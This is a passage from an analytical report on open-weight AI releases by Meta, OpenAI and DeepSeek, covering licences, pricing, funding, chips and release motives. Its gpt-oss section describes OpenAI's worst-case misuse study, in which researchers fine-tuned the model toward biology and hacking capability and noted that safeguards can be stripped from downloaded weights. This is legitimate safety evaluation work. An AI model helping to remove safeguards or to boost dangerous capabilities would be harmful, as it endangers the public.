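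Individuals who can afford the hardware can run the model too. At one byte per weight it takes up 816 gigabytes, and two of Apple's most powerful Mac Studio desktops together have 1,024 gigabytes of memory. For each token the machines must read the 42 billion active parameters, or 42 gigabytes. One Mac reads about 1,200 gigabytes a second. If the two take turns, each handling its own part of the model, they can produce at most about 28 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person but much too slow for a company with many users.

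Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the index in October, according to *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China* (Mousicos, 2026). It trailed Moonshot's Kimi K3, available since July, so it did not advance the frontier of open-weight models. It mattered more to anyone who wanted an American model. Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that had been better than the best Western one, and thought Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the start-up Reflection, had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

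Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date. Amazon's Ergo probably surpassed it less than seven weeks later. Ergo scores 5 points higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Lambert considered the closest model to Muse Spark Open.

### The Muse licence

Meta wrote a new licence for the larger model instead of reusing Glimmer's Apache licence. Lambert summarised the new licence as having four main conditions and criticised it for combining nearly every restriction that open-model developers had tried in recent years.

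The first is attribution. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse". Meta had the same rule for Llama 3, with the label "Built with Meta Llama 3". Moonshot has tried something similar with Kimi, but Lambert says almost nobody complies.

The second is a revenue threshold. A company that deploys the model needs a separate agreement with Meta if its entire business earns more than $20 million a month. Llama's licence instead required Meta's permission if a company's products had more than 700 million monthly users, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms. Only a handful of companies have that many users, and several of them compete with Meta for people's attention. The new threshold applies to far more businesses, including every large cloud company. It gives Meta a way to collect money from resellers, which fits with its new interest in selling access.

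Amazon's threshold for Ergo is also $20 million, but over twelve months. A company that earns $100 million a year and wants to host both models would need a contract with Amazon but not with Meta. Seven hosting services, including Together AI, Fireworks AI and Groq, offered Muse Spark Open on its first day. Those above Meta's threshold presumably have agreements with Meta.

The licence also requires users to accept a list of forbidden uses, as Llama's did. Meta relies on the safety training to stop people who ignore the list.

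The terms on outputs may matter most to other developers. According to Lambert, all the other conditions also apply to text the model produces and to models derived from it. A start-up might use Muse Spark Open to write a million practice problems and train its own model on them. It is unclear whether that model must carry the Muse label, or whether a large company using it would need to negotiate with Meta. Because of this uncertainty, a cautious lawyer would advise the start-up to use a model with an MIT licence instead.

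Meta had loosened this part of the Llama licence over time. Llama 3's terms banned using its outputs to improve a competing language model, but by Llama 3.2 Meta allowed it if the new model's name began with "Llama". The Muse terms are also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's August essay, which defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

The licence still permits a company to use the model internally for research and applications. Lambert objects that a complicated custom licence is an unnecessary risk for a developer trying to win back users. He wrote that licences haven't yet determined which models people adopt, but that they could later.

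### Why Meta closed its models, and why it came back

Llama 4's failure led Meta to replace the people in charge, but it is less clear why this would lead Meta to close its weights. A developer whose model trails the competition can't charge much for it, so it loses little by publishing the weights. Meta has published models it could spare and withheld its best ones, which suggests that it closed Muse Spark because the model was good enough to be worth keeping private.

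Fortune dates Meta's turn away from openness to the Scale AI deal. Within weeks of Wang's arrival, Meta reportedly discussed dropping Behemoth. Wang was an outsider with no attachment to Llama, and LeCun, a prominent defender of open research, left the company. The change in leadership probably helps explain when Meta retreated from openness. It doesn't explain the return, because Wang was still in charge in October and promoted Muse Spark Open himself.

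Money explains more about Meta's release decisions. Zuckerberg said on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that at the end of 2025 he and Wang were about to commit $100 billion or $200 billion to computing before seeing the models. A company that spends so much wants every source of revenue it can get. Advertising still pays for most of the spending, and *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes this as an advantage over laboratories that depend on API fees and subscriptions. Meta has already spent the training money by the time a model is finished, so the cost of publishing it is the sales Meta loses afterwards.

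Those losses shrink quickly once a better model is on sale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns $40 million a month in profit while it is Meta's best. When its successor arrives, four-fifths of the customers switch, and the old model earns $8 million a month. If Meta publishes the weights at launch, it risks $40 million a month. If it waits for the successor, it risks $8 million a month, plus any profit lost from customers who would have paid for the new model but settle for the free one. Fewer customers will settle if the paid model is much better. By this reasoning, the best time to publish version 1.2 was just after the launch of a much better model, and Meta published it three days after Muse Wonder.

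Meta's stated reasons for keeping some models closed include safety. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang cited security and performance when he explained why Muse Wonder would stay proprietary. Some evidence suggests that Meta takes the risk seriously. It put Muse Spark Open through additional safety training, accepted a slightly lower score, and checked the model against the release thresholds in its own risk framework.

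How much safety Meta gains by withholding a model depends on what other developers have already published. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was stronger than Muse Spark 1.2 and had been free to download since the summer, so Meta's release gave criminals little they didn't already have. Muse Wonder appears to be well ahead of every open-weight model, which makes the safety case for keeping it closed much stronger. The commercial case is also stronger, and outsiders can't tell which one decided the matter. If Meta kept a model closed long after the model had stopped earning money, that would be some evidence of a safety motive.

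Chinese competition has given Meta reasons both to close its models and to open them. In January 2025 DeepSeek published versions of its R1 reasoning model built on Llama's weights, which supported Zuckerberg's concern that open releases help competitors. By the summer of 2026 Chinese developers had better open models than Meta's, so Meta could no longer hold them back by closing its own and would only leave them the users. Lambert has found that Western open models attract "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones of the same size and ability, so Meta could expect a large audience even for a model released months after its Chinese equivalents. Demand for open models was also rising. Businesses were worried about their AI bills and about security incidents involving closed models, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

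Meta also had political and publicity reasons to release an open model. Zuckerberg used the August release to ask for lower barriers for American open models while some people in Washington were discussing a ban on open models, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* noted. A company that still publishes American open models is in a better position to oppose such a ban than one that has stopped. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, pointed out that the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act rewards this split between open and closed models. Fortune (2026) also suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Constellation's analyst suspected that Zuckerberg "just wants to be in the conversation".

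These motives explain why Meta publishes models at all, but publishing a weaker model serves most of them nearly as well as publishing the flagship. Safety concerns and the risk of losing sales explain why it doesn't publish its best model. The biggest change since 2024 is that Meta now has a model worth paying for and a business that sells it.

### One step behind the flagship

Wang said Meta will not open its strongest models but will keep releasing good open ones, according to the Chinese news report *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (IT之家, 2026). In September, when Muse Spark 1.3 was Meta's best model, the company had not decided whether to publish it but still planned to publish 1.2, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Version 1.2 was then one model behind Meta's best, and it was two behind by the time its weights came out, because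 Muse Wonder had launched.

This is only one case, since Glimmer is too small to count, so it doesn't establish a pattern. Two policies would explain why Meta released version 1.2 but keeps Muse Wonder closed today. Meta may publish each large model once it has something better to sell, or it may publish models only up to some level of capability and keep anything above that level closed permanently, however old it gets. These policies would lead to very different futures for open-weight AI.

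If Meta follows the first policy, the delay depends on how often it replaces its flagship. It released five successive top models between 8 April and 12 October, one every seven weeks on average. Meta published version 1.2's weights about two months after it began selling access to the model. That delay is short, and Meta's lag in building models is now small too. If Muse Wonder really is about as good as GPT-6 Astra, which scores 57 on the index, publishing its weights would raise the top open-weight score from Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46 to about 57. No other open developer appears to have an unpublished model that could do this.

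Under the second policy, Meta never releases Muse Wonder's weights, and its open models fall further behind its closed ones with each generation. Wang's statement doesn't settle which policy Meta will follow, because Muse Wonder will stop being Meta's strongest model as soon as it has a successor, and Meta will have to choose then. The more its paid assistants and API earn by that time, the more Meta will lose by giving Muse Wonder away.

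## OpenAI: why a closed developer released gpt-oss

OpenAI makes its money by selling access to closed models through ChatGPT subscriptions and an API. On 5 August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Nvidia and Amazon can earn back the cost of a free model by selling computing, and Meta had no model sales to lose in 2024. OpenAI had no computing business to support, and the models it gave away were close to what it already sold.

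### What OpenAI published

Both are text-only reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 116.8 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and the smaller one has 20.9 billion. OpenAI stored most of the weights at about half a byte each so that the models could run on modest hardware. The larger model takes up a little over 60 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, so it runs on a good laptop.

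OpenAI chose the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which has no revenue threshold like the ones that Meta and Amazon later adopted. It kept the training data and most of its methods private.

Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the release the result of "billions of dollars of research", but OpenAI had already done most of that research for its paid products, with money from customers and investors.

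### How good the models were

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reported that gpt-oss-120b matched or beat o4-mini, one of the company's paid reasoning models, on several tests. The model card described it only as "approaching" o4-mini. Independent tests in Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) placed gpt-oss-120b above the older o3-mini but below o4-mini and o3.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days later. The table combines scores from the model card with those in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* and *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025).

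| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 91.7% | 92.5% | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 60.7% | 62.4% | 74.9% |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult medical conversations) | 10.8% | 30.0% | 46.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 34.2% | 44.4% | 88% |

The mathematics scores look almost equal because all three models scored near the top of the scale. In code editing, which businesses pay for, GPT-5 scored twice as high as OpenAI's best open-weight model.

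Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese models. Artificial Analysis made the comparison, and gpt-oss-120b scored 58 on its index at the time, against 59 for DeepSeek's R1 and 64 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The release therefore did not advance the open frontier, but it gave people the best American open-weight model and the best open-weight model that fit on a single chip. R1 needed more than ten times as much memory.

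OpenAI wrote that open models lower barriers for emerging markets, but it trained gpt-oss mostly on English text, and the models were weaker in some of the languages spoken in those markets. On a translated exam, gpt-oss-120b scored 84.6% in French and 62.4% in Yoruba, a Nigerian language. In Yoruba, o3 scored 78.0%, and even o3-mini scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b.

All of this is now out of date. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs gpt-oss-120b* gives the open model 12 points and OpenAI's July 2026 model 47. The index's tests have changed so much that the 12 can't be compared with the earlier 58. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. gpt-oss-120b* gives the newer closed model 53. Epoch AI ranked GPT-5 first of 136 models at its release and now ranks it 71st of 242.

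At least 17 companies still host gpt-oss-120b, mainly because it is fast and cheap. It costs $0.11 per index task, compared with $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting. But GPT-5.6 Sol costs $0.26 at its lowest setting and scores 33, so the price advantage is now small for anyone who needs good answers. OpenAI also uses gpt-oss-120b as a public benchmark for hardware. In August 2026, *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* reported how fast OpenAI's new chip runs the model.

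### Altman's 2022 email and the motives in 2025

Almost three years before gpt-oss, on 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before Stability AI, a start-up known for its free image generator, or anyone else released a similar model. He thought releasing it first would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public as evidence in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted it on his blog.

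GPT-3 was more than two years old when Altman wrote this, and OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4, so he was proposing to give away something the company could easily spare.

Some of his colleagues had similar aims. In text messages from 2022 that appear in techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, worried that the company's open-source work was not going "far enough to really hurt stability", meaning Stability AI. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wanted to reach as many developers as possible and hoped to set standards for them. She also mentioned "maintaining lead, reducing competition".

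These messages are unusually good evidence because they were not meant for the public. But they concern a language model that OpenAI never released, and the market had changed by 2025. Chinese developers had already published stronger models than gpt-oss, so its release was unlikely to discourage them. It also didn't stop American start-ups such as Reflection from raising money to build open models.

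DeepSeek's R1 is a more likely immediate cause. Days after its release in January 2025, Altman told a Reddit user that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on publishing weights. In the same answer, which Willison quotes in full, Altman said that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy was "not our current highest priority". By the end of March, OpenAI had announced an open model. Goldman called the eventual release a strategic response to open-source competition, and the timing supports this.

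OpenAI attributed the release to customer demand. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before the launch with partners including the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake. Customer demand is a believable explanation because a hospital or bank that can't send its data to OpenAI would not have bought the closed model. OpenAI loses no sales by giving such a customer free weights, though it earns nothing from them either.

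Gpt-oss may bring in revenue later. OpenAI made it compatible with the interface developers use for its paid models, so a program written for one needs little rewriting to use the other. In the launch announcement, OpenAI recommended the paid API to anyone who wanted image input or built-in tools. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the open models as "complementary to the other products that we release".

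The company also made a political case for the release. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) announced that gpt-oss would become part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme for building AI infrastructure with allied governments. The programme served OpenAI's sales as well as foreign policy. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) had explained in May that OpenAI needed to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off. A government worried about depending on an American company may find OpenAI easier to deal with if it also offers a model that it cannot switch off.

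Politics probably affected how OpenAI presented the release more than whether it happened. The Trump administration called for more American open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but OpenAI had announced its plan to release one almost four months earlier.

### How a weaker free model protects a paid one

How much a customer will pay for a closed model depends on the best free alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm gets $100 of value a day from OpenAI's flagship and $70, after running costs, from the best model it can download. The firm will pay OpenAI up to $30 a day. If OpenAI releases a free model worth $65, that limit stays the same, but if the free model is worth $90, the limit falls to $10. A developer can therefore give away a model no better than the best free rival without reducing what it can charge for its flagship.

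Customers who were willing to use Chinese models and had the hardware could run Qwen3 235B, which scored higher than gpt-oss-120b. For customers who avoided Chinese models or had only one chip, gpt-oss-120b was the best free option, so OpenAI did put some sales at risk by releasing it.

Of OpenAI's paid models, o4-mini risked losing the most sales to gpt-oss-120b. Hosting companies charged a median of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens for the open model, while OpenAI charged $1.10 and $4.40 for o4-mini. In Artificial Analysis' tests, gpt-oss-120b also used a quarter as many tokens as o4-mini, so its output for the same work cost about a twenty-fifth as much. But two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which replaced o4-mini as a selling point and gave customers who wanted the best results a new reason to pay.

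The strategy in Altman's 2022 email goes further, because it also keeps future competitors from starting. A start-up might need $50 million to train a model as good as GPT-3 and expect to make $80 million by selling access to it. If OpenAI gives away an equally good model, the price of access falls to the cost of hosting and the expected $80 million disappears. Investors then won't fund the training, and the start-up never gets the staff, customers and revenue it would have needed to build a rival to GPT-4. OpenAI gives up sales of an old model to protect sales of a new one. If this works, users get a better free model today but probably fewer open models later, because some of the companies that would have released them never get started.

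It works only for a developer that is well ahead and publishes before others do. OpenAI was ahead in 2022 but didn't publish, and by 2025 it was too late to be first.

OpenAI also tried to limit what competitors could learn from gpt-oss. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote before the launch that the company had used only publicly known components in the models, Goldman reported. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that developers in this position "minimize the IP leak" while still sharing something useful.

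### Estimating the worst-case misuse

Because a release is irreversible, OpenAI tried to find out beforehand how dangerous gpt-oss could become. Other developers had mostly measured how often a model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which attackers can change.

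The OpenAI researchers therefore fine-tuned their own versions of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They wanted to estimate what a skilled attacker could achieve with a computing budget of a million dollars or more. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, which it had judged below "High" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous capabilities. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two were about equal. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and gpt-oss stayed below o3. None of the models could complete an attack on a simulated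 network without hints.

To see how much danger a release would add, Wallace and colleagues also tested three open models that people could already download: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these performed close to gpt-oss or better, although gpt-oss was clearly better at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI cited these findings when it decided to release the model.

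The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the other open models the same extra training. But it may understate what an attacker could do, because the researchers had little specialised training data, gave the model simple tools, and used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones in most of their biology tests.

A bigger problem is that a model can pass this comparison if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last release. If ten developers release such models in turn, the tenth may be very dangerous even though no single release made much difference. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and wanted developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

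By that standard, OpenAI could hardly have released the weights of its best system even in 2025. It had already treated ChatGPT Agent, released that July, as having "High" capability in biology, and anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights. Safety and sales therefore both favoured an open model weaker than the flagship. The safety objection has since become stronger. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, its first model at that level.

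### No successor yet, and Google's Gemma

As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have released any general-purpose open-weight language model since gpt-oss. It released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, but that is a version of gpt-oss trained to check content against a written policy. OpenAI's listed release announcements from 9 July to 4 November 2026 include several closed GPT models and no open ones, and the GPT-6.2 models released in mid-November are also closed. A user on OpenAI's developer forum proposed a second gpt-oss distilled from GPT-5.5 in the thread *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*.

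OpenAI would now find it harder to justify a successor to gpt-oss commercially. It sells GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as nearly as intelligent as GPT-6 Astra, at a fifth of Astra's token prices. An open model good enough to draw users from Kimi K3.1 Pro might also take customers from cheaper products such as Sol. The political case for a successor is also weaker, because Amazon, Meta and Nvidia all publish American open models.

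OpenAI could still change the open frontier quickly, because it builds models at or near the closed frontier and is behind only in what it publishes. If it again released an open-weight model about half a year behind its closed ones, that model would probably roughly match the best open-weight models, which trail the best closed models by a similar margin.

Google, another closed developer, publishes smaller models much more regularly. It has released four generations of Gemma since February 2024, using research and technology from its closed Gemini models. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as gpt-oss-120b. In late spring 2026 that Gemma model trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro by about 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index, so it posed little threat to sales of Gemini. Google released earlier versions of Gemma under its own licence, which listed forbidden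 uses, and switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4.

Google has more ways than OpenAI to profit from a free model. It rents out computers with its own chips, and it makes Android, on which small models can run. Its steady releases also give developers some reason to expect a better Gemma, whereas gpt-oss users have waited 16 months for an upgrade that OpenAI has not promised.

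## DeepSeek: open release as research policy

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, usually publishes its best model on the day it starts selling access to it, under a licence that lets anyone resell the model without paying a fee. Meta and OpenAI keep their best models closed, and Amazon restricts resale. DeepSeek also has no chip, cloud or advertising business for a free model to support. It could afford this policy for its first three years because its founder's hedge fund financed the company.

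### High-Flyer's money and the new investors

Liang Wenfeng made his fortune with High-Flyer, a fund that uses software to trade on statistical patterns. He was buying thousands of Nvidia chips before most people had heard of large language models. "We didn't take him seriously," recalled a business partner quoted by Fortune (2025). In 2023 he founded DeepSeek to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence.

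High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only backer until 2026, according to kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*. A start-up funded by venture capital usually has to show growing revenue before it can raise more. Liang controlled both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, so nobody could require that of him. In a July 2024 interview, available in English from MR Online, he said DeepSeek was not after quick profits and wanted to take part in global innovation.

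DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in the most, around 20 billion yuan, although people had expected a state chip fund to lead the round. Tencent invested about 10 billion yuan and a national AI fund just under 1 billion (刘, 2026, *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*). One investor dropped out of the talks because DeepSeek disclosed too little about how it would make money and how shareholders could eventually sell their shares.

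A larger round followed in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports, based on company records, that the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, now valued at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Together with the first round's outside investors, who paid 30 billion yuan for about 7.5% before dilution, they own just under a quarter of the company. The state's share is small. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, provided 7.7% of the second round, which gives it about 1.3% of DeepSeek, and the national AI fund has about 0.2%.

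Liang probably still has firm control, but he has given up his principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization" (quoted in Sinocism, 2026). DeepSeek plans to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027, according to *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026).

### The releases and their prices

DeepSeek published all the models in the table under the permissive MIT licence and released their weights when it opened the hosted service. Prices are per million tokens, and the input price is for text the system hasn't recently processed.

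| Model | Release | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | $0.28 | $0.42 |
| V4 (preview) | Spring 2026 | Later cut to a quarter | Later cut to a quarter |
| V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | $0.15 off-peak, $0.30 peak | $0.60 off-peak, $1.20 peak |

DeepSeek generally publishes its models' weights with almost no delay, so its 13-point deficit to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is entirely due to slower development. R1 is a partial exception, because DeepSeek had offered a preview version in its chat app two months earlier without publishing the weights.

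V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters and uses 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. DeepSeek (2026) announced that the model beat the larger V4 Pro, and began sending V4 Pro customers to it until a V4.1 Pro is ready. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, found that early outside tests made a stronger case for the model's price than for any clear lead in ability.

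At a four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026, Liang explained how DeepSeek sets prices. A transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, and the news site Huxiu (2026), which published the text, warned that the transcription software may have got names and numbers wrong. The main message is probably genuine, because TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported it two months before the leak.

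According to the transcript, DeepSeek charges enough to recover the cost of its servers in about ten months. Liang called this a reasonable profit and said doubling the price would nearly double revenue, because customers would use almost as many tokens. Although he is deliberately giving up money, at that rate a server would still earn back its price 3.6 times over three years if prices held. When someone at the meeting objected that this was too much profit, Liang agreed there was room to cut.

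The low price also protects DeepSeek from resellers. Liang said that a company like Alibaba or Tencent would have costs several times higher if it ran the same model, because it lacked DeepSeek's optimisations. If he is right, rivals can legally host the model but can't make money at DeepSeek's price. Amazon and Meta use their licences to get paid by large resellers, while DeepSeek can leave its licence open and undercut resellers on price.

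Much of the saving comes from caching. An AI agent working on a software project repeatedly sends the model the same files, and DeepSeek stores the intermediate results instead of recomputing them. It charges $0.003 per million tokens for cached input at off-peak times. In a two-hour sample of its traffic, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and 97.2% of the input came from the cache. At those rates, the input for an average request costs about 0.07 cents, compared with about 1.5 cents without the cache.

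### Liang's reasons for openness

In the 2024 interview, Liang argued that openness attracts talent and earns respect, and that secrecy gives only temporary protection. DeepSeek's record since then supports some of these claims.

On talent, he argued that engineers feel a sense of achievement when others build on their work. He repeated this at a meeting in 2026 and said that DeepSeek loses fewer people than its competitors do. Staff cheered in the company's group chat when it cut V4's price by three quarters. But at the same meeting he called keeping the team together the one thing he could not compromise on, and said that departures had been DeepSeek's biggest risk until the funding round gave employees share options. Luo Fuli, for example, worked on DeepSeek's V2 and went on to lead Xiaomi's MiMo team. Openness may help recruit idealistic researchers, but DeepSeek evidently also had to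 offer them a share of the company.

The case for reputation is stronger. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, and DeepSeek, previously little known outside the industry, had become famous. R1 would have drawn attention as a closed model too, since it was good and cheap. But releasing the weights let outsiders check what it could do and let other companies put it in their own products. Liang says DeepSeek's API now needs no sales staff because customers come by themselves. Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan in its second funding round and raised about 105.5 billion.

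Liang's claim about secrecy is the hardest to test. He pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI's closed approach had not stopped others from catching up, and open models have since trailed closed ones by a few months, which fits his claim. But Moonshot overtook DeepSeek partly by using DeepSeek's published designs, so openness may have shortened DeepSeek's lead. DeepSeek also keeps some secrets, including its training data and parts of the system that makes its service cheap.

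By 2026 Liang had added a political argument, telling investors that AI might eventually make up 10% of the economy and that anyone who tried to keep all of that would meet too much resistance to succeed. By his reasoning, sharing the gains should make DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI. Nobody can check this yet, but it explains why he treats openness and low prices as a single policy, which he calls "restraint".

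### R1's effect on Chinese rivals

R1 changed Baidu's behaviour most visibly. Robin Li, its chief executive, had been China's best-known defender of closed models. In February 2025 Baidu announced it would publish its next Ernie models, and Li told investors that DeepSeek had taught the company how much open release helps adoption. Tencent added R1 to its own assistant within weeks, although it had a competing model. Moonshot's reasoning model, launched on the same day as R1, stayed closed, but the company published its next flagship, Kimi K2, in July.

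The timing suggests that R1 influenced these decisions, but only Baidu's chief executive clearly said so. Alibaba had been publishing its Qwen models since 2023, so R1 did not start open release in China. R1 showed that a small company could become world-famous by giving away its best model, and it made it hard to charge for a weaker one. Liang thinks some competitors followed reluctantly, and told investors that openness at Zhipu, now Z.ai, felt "forced". If he is right, these companies may close their models again once they have something customers will pay for.

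### What other developers took

Developers have copied DeepSeek's methods as well as its release policy. One of the most widely used is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, which teaches a model to reason by trial and error. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward *r*. The training algorithm then calculates how much better each answer is than the group's average:

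*advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards*

If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, and GRPO makes the model more likely to write text like the right answers. The usual method before GRPO was to train a second large model to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. Alibaba's Qwen team and Nvidia have adopted it.

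DeepSeek's V2 also introduced a way to compress the cache described above, in which a language model normally stores a long list of numbers for every token it has read. According to DeepSeek's Chinese announcement of V4.1 Flash, the cache has shrunk by a factor of 437 since the company's first model. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on the design of DeepSeek's V3, including the compressed cache, and Z.ai's GLM-5 uses a DeepSeek technique that lets the model skip most of a long text at each step. Baidu has used DeepSeek-OCR as the base for a model that turns images into vector graphics, according to a headline from the news site TechNode.

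DeepSeek matters more to the open frontier than its score of 33 suggests, because Moonshot and others have repeatedly used its ideas. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, Moonshot would still have the best open-weight model, but it and the others would lose a source of ideas.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

American export rules limit what DeepSeek can buy from Nvidia. According to Huxiu's summary of the May meeting, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American developers have, and had secured 16,000 Huawei Ascend 950 chips.

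The main obstacle to using Ascend chips has been software. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and often run slowly on other chips until engineers rewrite their most demanding parts. DeepSeek did this work and released the code for free. On 20 October 2026 it published DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses on Ascend chips, under the Apache 2.0 licence.

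TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash. In DeepSeek's two-hour sample, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026) reports that each chip brought in 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. If 16,000 chips earned that all year, revenue would be about $2.5 billion, but DeepSeek chose the sample, and demand won't be that high around the clock.

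Huawei gets proof from a demanding customer that its chips work at scale, along with software that other customers can use. An analyst quoted in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) expects Huawei also to get better information for designing future chips, because DeepSeek can report problems it finds in real use. The day after the release, shares in several companies linked to Huawei's chips rose by the maximum that Chinese exchanges allow (Chu, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, 2026).

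DeepSeek gives chip software away so that it can buy chips more cheaply, whereas Nvidia gives models away to sell more chips. Liang told investors that he would rather not design his own chips if he could buy them at a reasonable price, and a second serious supplier makes a reasonable price more likely. Every Ascend chip used to serve customers also frees an Nvidia chip for training. But better software can't increase the number of chips Huawei makes, which Liang considered the main bottleneck, and the December results don't cover training a new flagship model on Ascend.

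The analyst in 科技日报 noted that DeepSeek has not fully published the distributed cache or the software that balances work between machines. Those parts are behind the 21-fold saving, so DeepSeek has kept much of its cost advantage over competitors who use the release.

### What could end the policy

A shortage of money is unlikely to end DeepSeek's open releases soon. Liang said that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all of the company's costs, including research. The 16,000 Ascend chips could bring that in if they averaged 40% of the rate in the December sample. DeepSeek has also raised about $23 billion in 2026. Costs will rise quickly because Liang plans to build large computing clusters, and a stock market listing would bring in shareholders who had not heard his case for restraint. Even then, raising prices would be an easier way to increase revenue than ending open releases. But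 higher prices would give resellers room to compete, and DeepSeek might then want a licence like Meta's.

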